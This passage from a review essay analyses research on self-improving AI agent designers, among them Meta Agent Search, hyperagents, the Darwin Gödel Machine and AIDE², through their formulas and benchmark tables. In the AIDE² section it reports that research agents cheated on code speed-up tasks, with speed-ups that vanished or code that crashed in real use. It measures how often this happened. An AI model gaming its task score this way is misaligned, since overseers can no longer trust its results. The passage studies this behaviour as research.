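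If the engineers also pinned advice on how to design cars to the wall, and revised it every year from experience, the advice would be part of their design method. The same would be true of advice given to a language model, because the model follows the instructions in its prompt. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, classifies systems by how they use what they have retained. It uses the term "self-evolution" when a system keeps changes it made from experience, and "recursive self-improvement" only when those changes also revise the improver and govern later learning.

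MetaSkill-Evolve shows that such a revision needn't involve code. It keeps one set of written skills for doing tasks and another for improving skills, and revises both. Niu and colleagues accept it as a system that improves its own improvement process. In Meta Agent Search, the archive contains agents for the meta agent to imitate or avoid, but the meta agent's instructions on how to design agents stay the same. If it could rewrite those instructions after each round, the search would count as recursive self-improvement, even if its code never changed.

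Replacing the designer only once is harder to classify. Suppose that after 30 rounds someone installs the best discovered agent as the new meta agent, runs one more search, and stops. A gain from the first search has changed the designer that produces the gains of the second, so the first premise is satisfied once. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a success of this kind "recursive gain". A successor shows recursive gain if it achieves a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than the system that produced it, or a greater improvement with the same resources. The paper reserves the term "recursive improvement" for gains that continue over several generations.

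Counting rounds alone would be misleading, because "less work" has to include the work of running the new designer. GPT-4o needed three to eight calls to write an agent, so 30 rounds took at most 240 calls. If the new designer made 41 calls per agent, as the best ARC agent does per puzzle, 20 rounds would take 820 calls. That is a third fewer rounds but more than three times as many design calls. The new designer might still take less work overall, because testing the agents usually takes far more work than writing them.

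If every round may replace the designer, the meta agent needs a subscript:

$$a_{t+1} \sim M_t(A_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = \text{the designer chosen after round } t.$$

A system that designs new designers is recursive in the structural sense that Duan and colleagues describe, whether or not the new designers are any good. It is effective only if the designers keep getting better under comparable budgets, and self-sustaining only if the gains outpace the growing difficulty of further improvement. Even in such systems, something usually stays fixed. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own code, for example, but Li and colleagues note that the rules for exploring the archive don't change. Recursion therefore varies in degree as well as kind, since a system may be able to rewrite its tools but not its tests, or its prompts but not its model.

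In the last case, people do part of the work. Suppose researchers use a discovered agent to check the solutions in a set of training data, train a better model on that data, and then make the new model the meta agent of the next search. A gain from one search has then improved the designer in the next, which satisfies the first premise even though no program has rewritten itself.

Burtsev would count Meta Agent Search as part of recursive self-improvement, because he treats recursive self-improvement as a property of the whole research system, including its people. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) attributes a similar view to Anthropic, which describes a continuum from people writing all the code to agents that design and train their own successors. A laboratory can be on this continuum even if every tool in it has a fixed design.

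The effect can also be spread over several laboratories. In Burtsev's model, let a 1% improvement at one laboratory lead to a further 0.6% there and 0.5% at a second laboratory, and let the same hold in the other direction. Each has a reproduction number of only 0.6 by itself, so its own improvements would die out. But if both improve by 1%, each gains 0.6% + 0.5% = 1.1% in the next cycle. In matrix form,

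$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its largest eigenvalue, 1.1, is the reproduction number of the pair. Together they are above the threshold.

A definition this wide also covers compilers, search engines and faster chips, since they help people build better AI too. It is then more interesting to ask how strong the feedback is and whether a particular tool contributes to it. Researchers could test this for discovered agents by training one model with the agents' help and another without it, then comparing how well the two models design agents. Hu and colleagues don't describe using their agents to help train a model, so Meta Agent Search could be part of a recursive process, but their work doesn't show that it has been.

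### Higher-order ADAS

Hu and colleagues claim less for their method than recursive self-improvement. They present it as a contribution to "AI-generating algorithms", a programme Clune set out in 2019 to replace the hand-made parts of AI with learned ones. Its three parts are learning architectures, learning the learning algorithms themselves, and generating environments to learn in. Hu and colleagues place their method in the first two, because it searches for agent designs and because it "learns to learn" when the meta agent reads its earlier results in context.

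Researchers usually demonstrate learning to learn by showing that a system needs fewer examples to master something new. The equivalent for Meta Agent Search would be showing that the meta agent needs fewer attempts to write a good agent as it gains experience. Hu and colleagues instead cite the sequence of ideas in the ARC search as evidence, which doesn't measure this. The Stanford comparison found no such benefit on the other four benchmarks.

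"Automated Design of Agentic Systems" lists a self-improving designer first among its directions for future work. Under the heading "Higher-order ADAS", it says that ADAS "can become self-referential" if it also improves the meta agent, and it suggests extending this to "the meta-meta agent, etc." This implies that the published search was not yet self-referential, which agrees with the verdict of Niu and colleagues.

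If a meta-meta agent searches for better meta agents, the designer of question-answering agents improves, but the meta-meta agent itself stays fixed. With any finite number of levels, nothing improves the designer at the top. Each added level also multiplies the computation required, because testing one candidate means running a whole search on the level below.

A self-referential system avoids the tower by letting one program work on itself. In Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang explain, the higher levels collapse into one because the program can also rewrite the part of itself that judges rewrites. *Dalek* (2026) describes two related practical systems. In STOP, a program that improves other programs receives its own code as input, and Hyperagents puts the task agent and the meta agent into one editable program. The Darwin Gödel Machine also reduces the work of judging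 a designer. Its agents write code, and rewriting an agent is a coding task, so a single benchmark score roughly measures both skills.

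## What changes when the meta agent may rewrite itself

A meta agent that may rewrite its own code can become a much better designer. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a meta agent edit itself while it worked on judging research papers and training a simulated robot. They then froze it and gave it a new task, grading mathematics, where it improved agents far more than its original version could. But the original version had a one-sentence prompt, so the result doesn't show that a self-rewriting designer beats a carefully written fixed one, such as the meta agent of Hu and colleagues.

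### The regress argument

Hu and colleagues suggested improving the fixed meta agent by adding a meta-meta agent above it. Zhang and colleagues argue that this leads to an infinite regress. A fixed designer limits the agents below it to what its own design allows, and another designer above it could lift that limit but would have limits of its own. They conclude that a system can escape this regress only if it can edit the part of itself that makes the edits.

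Improvement can continue even if the designer at the top is fixed. A meta agent that writes Python can in principle write any agent, so its design affects how soon it is likely to find a good one, not whether it can. Two or three levels might be enough if each added level helps less than the one below it.

Self-reference doesn't remove the fixed part either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that every working system has a fixed boundary. In theirs, the language model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing which agent to modify stay the same. Making the meta agent editable moves the boundary outward, but so does adding a level. The clearer advantage of self-reference is that it doesn't need an extra level.

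*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a system in which a single frozen model works at three levels, each with its own history. The model does the task, rewrites the scaffold used for the task, and rewrites the strategy for rewriting scaffolds. The paper argues for separate levels because merging them would make the optimiser inseparable from what it optimises. The top level can change how the system maintains its archive and which changes it keeps, both of which hyperagents leave fixed in the main experiments.

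### How a hyperagent works

A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which answers questions, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The search starts with one hyperagent in the archive. In each round, the algorithm picks a parent from the archive, and the parent's meta agent writes a modified version of the whole program. The algorithm tests the new task agent and adds the new program to the archive if it runs.

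Let $h$ be the chosen parent, $M_h$ its meta agent, $M_0$ the initial meta agent and $A_t$ the archive. The self-modifying search and the frozen version used for comparison draw the next program as follows:

$$h' \sim M_h(h, A_t) \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad h' \sim M_0(h, A_t).$$

In the frozen version, the initial meta agent makes every edit, whatever the later programs contain.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

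$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - \alpha_{\text{mid}})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the program's score, $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three best scores so far, and $n_i$ is the number of working children it already has. Suppose $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is 0.60. A program that scores 0.60 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 0.40 and has none gets 0.12. The weaker program is slightly more likely to be picked because nobody has tried building on it.

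This formula never scores the meta agent directly. A program with an excellent designer but a poor task agent gets a low weight, and if its descendants do well, they receive the higher weights. Better designers can still spread, because programs that inherit them tend to score higher.

Zhang and colleagues kept the first hyperagent very simple. Its task agent makes a single model call. Its meta agent has a command line and a file editor, and its whole prompt is "Modify any part of the codebase at", followed by the location of the code. The program also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left, but the printed prompt includes neither.

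Over a run, the meta agents added much of what was missing. They wrote code to read the test results before editing, to record scores across generations, and to make bolder changes when many rounds were left. One also kept notes. For paper review, it wrote that generation 55 was 63% accurate but rejected too many papers, generation 64 was 61% accurate and better balanced, and generation 66 fell to 52% because it accepted 94% of papers. It recommended combining the strictness of generation 55 with the balance of generation 64. AFlow has a similar record built in.

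In a side experiment, the system could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which at first picked them at random. It soon replaced random choice with standard formulas for balancing good candidates against untried ones. The average test score over paper review and robot training was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the rewritten rules and 0.532 with the human-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

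### Scores with a frozen and a self-modifying designer

In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes a function that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour, and a learning algorithm trains the robot to raise that score. The agents practised on a walking task, but the final test was to get the robot's torso as high as possible. Directly rewarding height produces a robot that stands tall but never learns to jump.

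Each search covered both subjects and lasted 100 rounds. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did the editing, and GPT-4o judged the papers. Zhang and colleagues ran every version five times. The table gives the median test score, with the published 95% interval in parentheses.

| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Frozen meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
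| Self-modifying, but no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Self-modifying hyperagent | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

With only five runs, a 95% bootstrap interval for the median stretches from the lowest run to the highest. The table therefore shows that the worst self-modifying run beat the best frozen run in both subjects, though only by 0.355 to 0.348 in robot reward design. If the two versions were equally good, all five self-modifying runs would beat all five frozen runs in only one of 252 experiments on average, so luck between runs is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

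The runs may not have used equal computation. Zhang and colleagues gave each version the same number of rounds, but a rewritten meta agent can make more model calls per round than the original, up to a time limit.

### Why the frozen version scored zero

The initial agent scored 0.0 on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that part of the early improvement came from learning the required format. The initial score therefore does not measure how well GPT-4o judges papers.

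The format problem probably explains most of the gap of 0.710. One evolved agent accepted 99% of papers and was still right 49% of the time, so an agent should score about 0.5 just by giving readable answers, without judging the papers. The best frozen run scored 0.130 after 100 rounds, so most of its answers must still have been unusable. The self-modifying version gained about 0.5 by making its answers readable and another 0.2 by judging the papers better.

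The same problem may have affected the robot scores. An agent that got none of its first ten papers right was not fully tested in either subject and received zero for the remaining tasks. The frozen version would often have failed this check, making its good robot designs harder to identify.

Zhang and colleagues say that the frozen version replicates the approach of Hu and colleagues. It does share the fixed designer and the growing archive, but the designers are very different:

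| | Meta Agent Search | Frozen hyperagent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Role, goal, benchmark description, sample question, list of common mistakes | One sentence |
| Earlier scores | In the prompt | In files that the prompt doesn't mention |
| Starting archive | Usually five or seven published designs | One agent that makes a single model call |
| Answer format | Handled by the framework | Left for the meta agent to discover |
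| Checks on new code | Two rounds of reflection and up to five repairs | None prescribed |

The original meta agent would almost certainly have scored above zero on paper review, so the experiment measures how much self-modification helps a designer that starts with almost nothing.

The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is a fairer comparison. People wrote the prompt it uses to decide what to change, which includes the task, a report of the results and a log of the agent's work. It scored 0.590 and 0.348. The hyperagents' median was higher in both subjects, but neither difference was statistically significant. A human-written prompt therefore produced most of the gain, although this version could still improve the code that carries out the changes.

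### Measuring how good a designer is

A search with a changing designer mixes two effects: the agents improve, and so may the designer. Zhang and colleagues separate them with a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. They freeze a meta agent $M$, give it a starting task agent $A$ and let it produce $k$ new task agents $A_1, \dots, A_k$. If $E$ is the score on a fixed set of tasks, then

$$\text{imp@}k = \max_{1 \le i \le k} E(A_i) - E(A).$$

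If the starting agent scores 0.40 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.55, imp@50 is 0.15. Zhang and colleagues used validation tasks to choose the best agent and separate test tasks to measure its gain, so a lucky test score couldn't affect which agent they chose.

The researchers measured imp@50 on grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, which was not part of the earlier runs. The agent reads a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and marking guidelines, then assigns one of four grades. The score is the share of grades that match those of human experts.

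From each of the five earlier runs, Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent whose descendants had improved the most. They calculated its growth score as

$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|} \sum_{j \in D(i)} (\alpha_j - \alpha_i)\, 0.6^{d(i,j)},$$

where $D(i)$ is the set of its descendants and $d(i,j)$ is the number of generations between the two programs. Suppose a program scores 0.50, its child scores 0.60 and two grandchildren score 0.70. Its growth score is (0.1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.36) / 3, or 0.068. Later gains count for less because they depend more on the designers in between.

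They then transferred the whole program, only its meta agent, only its task agent, or neither. Any part they didn't transfer started in its initial form.

| Transferred part | imp@50 in the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

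The "neither" and "meta agent only" conditions give an early and a late designer, respectively, the same starting point and the same number of attempts. The late designer won by a wide margin in every run. This is direct evidence that self-modification improved the designer and that the improvement carried over to a new subject.

It is less clear how much the designer had learned. The initial task agent scored 0.0 on grading because its answers were, as before, in the wrong format. The transferred task agents also started at or near zero. A designer could therefore gain a great deal by reading the results, noticing that every answer had failed, and correcting the format. The evolved meta agents had learned to read the results, which the initial prompt never mentioned.

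ProofAutoGrader, an existing human-written grader, scored 0.670 using a readable answer, good instructions and one model call per solution. This is slightly above the best transferred designer's score, so much of the gain of 0.62 may have come from a few basic repairs. Someone could check this by adding two sentences to the initial meta agent's prompt, telling it to read the earlier results and fix whatever caused the failures, and then measuring its imp@50.

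Zhang and colleagues ran a search that began with ProofAutoGrader and a transferred meta agent, so the format was right from the start. After 200 rounds, the score on 100 test tasks rose from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search, it rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct solutions but worse at recognising fully correct ones. This shows that the system can improve a working agent, but only by a few points.

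### Whether the designer has to keep changing

The transferred meta agents worked well in the imp@50 experiment even though they were frozen. Zhang and colleagues also ran longer searches on the same grading task, letting the meta agent keep rewriting itself.

| Starting hyperagent | Meta agent during the search | Rounds | Median test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Frozen | 50 | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
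| Transferred | Frozen | 50 | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |
| Initial | Self-modifying | 200 | 0.610 (0.510–0.680) |
| Transferred | Self-modifying | 200 | 0.640 (0.550–0.720) |

Self-modification clearly helped the initial hyperagent. It did little for the transferred hyperagents, which already had a good meta agent. Their median was only 0.010 higher than with a frozen meta agent, even with four times as many rounds.

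These results also don't show that improvements build on one another. If improvements did, the transferred hyperagents should have gained a growing lead over those that started from scratch. They finished 0.030 ahead, which was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues point out that each further point is harder to gain at this level, so the scores could understate a real difference. They also report that progress levels off within a few hundred rounds, and they don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

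The designer's quality therefore seems to matter more than whether it can change. Self-modification is one way to get a good designer, and a big advantage is that nobody has to write the designer's instructions by hand, which Hu and colleagues had to do. The missing experiment would run two copies of their meta agent on the same computing budget, one frozen and one allowed to rewrite its own prompt and procedure.

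### The frozen designer in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The 2025 Darwin Gödel Machine paper contains an earlier comparison of this kind. In the full system, each agent modifies its own code, so an agent that has become a better programmer also makes the next modifications. In the frozen version, the original agent makes all the modifications. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system for 80 rounds on each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and report that it significantly outperformed the frozen version.

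This frozen designer was less limited than the one in the hyperagent experiments because it received detailed feedback on failures in every round. A human-written prompt gave the model the agent's code, a log of an attempt at a task and the results of the hidden tests. The model then proposed one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer, and the agent carried it out.

It is also plausible that self-modification helps, because later agents had better editing tools than the original and so should make fewer mistakes when they edit an agent.

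But the same human-written step decides what to change in both versions, so the comparison shows the value of improving the agent that carries out the changes. It doesn't show whether that agent has to keep changing. Testing that would require freezing the best discovered agent and using it to make all the modifications in a new search, as the imp@k experiment does.

Hyperagents can rewrite the planning step too. Zhang and colleagues found that this made little difference on Polyglot. The hyperagents' score on the full benchmark rose by 18.3 points, from 8.4% to 26.7%, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's rose by 16.5. An editable planning step matters more outside programming, where an agent that gets better at its task may be no better at modifying code. Zhang and colleagues give the example of writing poetry.

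### Research agents that improve research agents

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI. Each of its task agents is itself an optimiser that edits a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, to raise a measurable score. This is much closer to designing agents than answering school mathematics questions is, and one of the three kinds of task is improving an agent's scaffold.

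The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on each task until it has spent a fixed amount of money, then submits one solution. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The new version replaces the old one only if its solutions score higher on data that the research agent never sees. With $\hat{x}_t$ as the solution submitted for task $t$ and $r_t$ as its hidden score, the grade of research agent $a$ over $T$ tasks is

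$$g(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\hat{x}_t).$$

The fixed budget covers both model calls and the cost of running the solutions, so an agent can't win by spending more.

Claude Opus 4.7 ran the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash ran the inner one. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

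The count of seven accepted rewrites is, alone, weak evidence for the sustained trend that Srikanth and colleagues see. If 100 unrelated agents were tested in random order, we would expect about 4.2 of those after the first to beat every earlier score. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the average over the three runs was 4.3.

The tests on other benchmarks are much better evidence that the agents improved. None of these benchmarks influenced the search, and all the agents worked under the same limits. The figure after ± is one standard error.

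| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

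The final agent clearly beat the starting agent on the first three benchmarks and probably did on the fourth, which consists of one task with three runs. It clearly beat the human-engineered agent only on ALE-Bench, and the two were practically equal on FML-Bench.

The final agent also cheated less than the starting one, although the search hadn't selected for this. Srikanth and colleagues checked 38 cases in which an agent had to speed up code, and counted those where the speed-up largely vanished or the code crashed in real use. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one. The human-engineered agent's rate was 39%, which is only three more cases than the final agent.

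One of the discovered changes is relevant to the archive problem in Meta Agent Search. The starting agent put the full history of earlier attempts into its prompts, while the final agent used a short summary. By the end of a run, the final agent's prompts were about 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on two of the other benchmarks. El and colleagues likewise found that a designer did no better when it read the full archive than when it read seven agents.

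Despite the paper's title, the designer stayed the same throughout the main run. Weco's human-engineered agent made every rewrite, and each accepted research agent became the next one it edited. In this respect the run resembles Meta Agent Search, but it had a better designer, fixed budgets and harder tasks. The run's results therefore don't show what happens when the designer changes.

Srikanth and colleagues tested that separately, in what they call the ignition test. They put the agent discovered at step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-engineered designer. Each designer had three runs of 50 steps and began by improving the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the discovered designer and 0.782 for the human-engineered one. The discovered designer got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the other after about 40, but Srikanth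 and colleagues consider the results inconclusive because the runs varied so much.

This test isolates the designer, but it sets a demanding standard because it compares the discovered designer with the product of two years of engineering. The discovered designer could be far better than the starting agent and still only match that competitor. A third set of runs, with the starting agent as the designer, would show whether the search had improved the agent's ability to design. Cost is a serious obstacle, since every step requires running a research agent on the whole set of tasks.

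### When rewriting goes wrong

A designer can also make itself worse. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested self-modification with and without a tool that let a designer try draft changes on a training task before submitting them. They started from Meta-Harness, in which a fixed designer reads records of failed attempts and edits a scaffold. The self-modifying version could also edit its own prompts, tools and notes. Each search lasted six rounds, and the test was 108 real software issues.

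| Designer | Without the testing tool | With the testing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 39.2 ± 1.1% | 39.8 ± 1.4% |
| Self-modifying | 31.8 ± 1.4% | 41.1 ± 0.8% |

Without the tool, the self-modifying designer never beat the starting scaffold on the validation tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that it wrote false lessons into its own instructions because of noisy results. A fixed designer can also misread a result, but it doesn't turn the mistake into a rule for later rounds.

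With the tool, self-modification gave the highest score, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it helps when the designer can check its changes. Self-modification seems to do more harm without the tool than good with it. The 1.2-point lead over the fixed designer has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which reflects only repeated tests of the finished scaffolds because each of the four scores comes from a single search. The 31.8% is a second measurement of the starting scaffold, which first scored 34.0%, so retesting the same program changed its score by more than the difference between the two designers.
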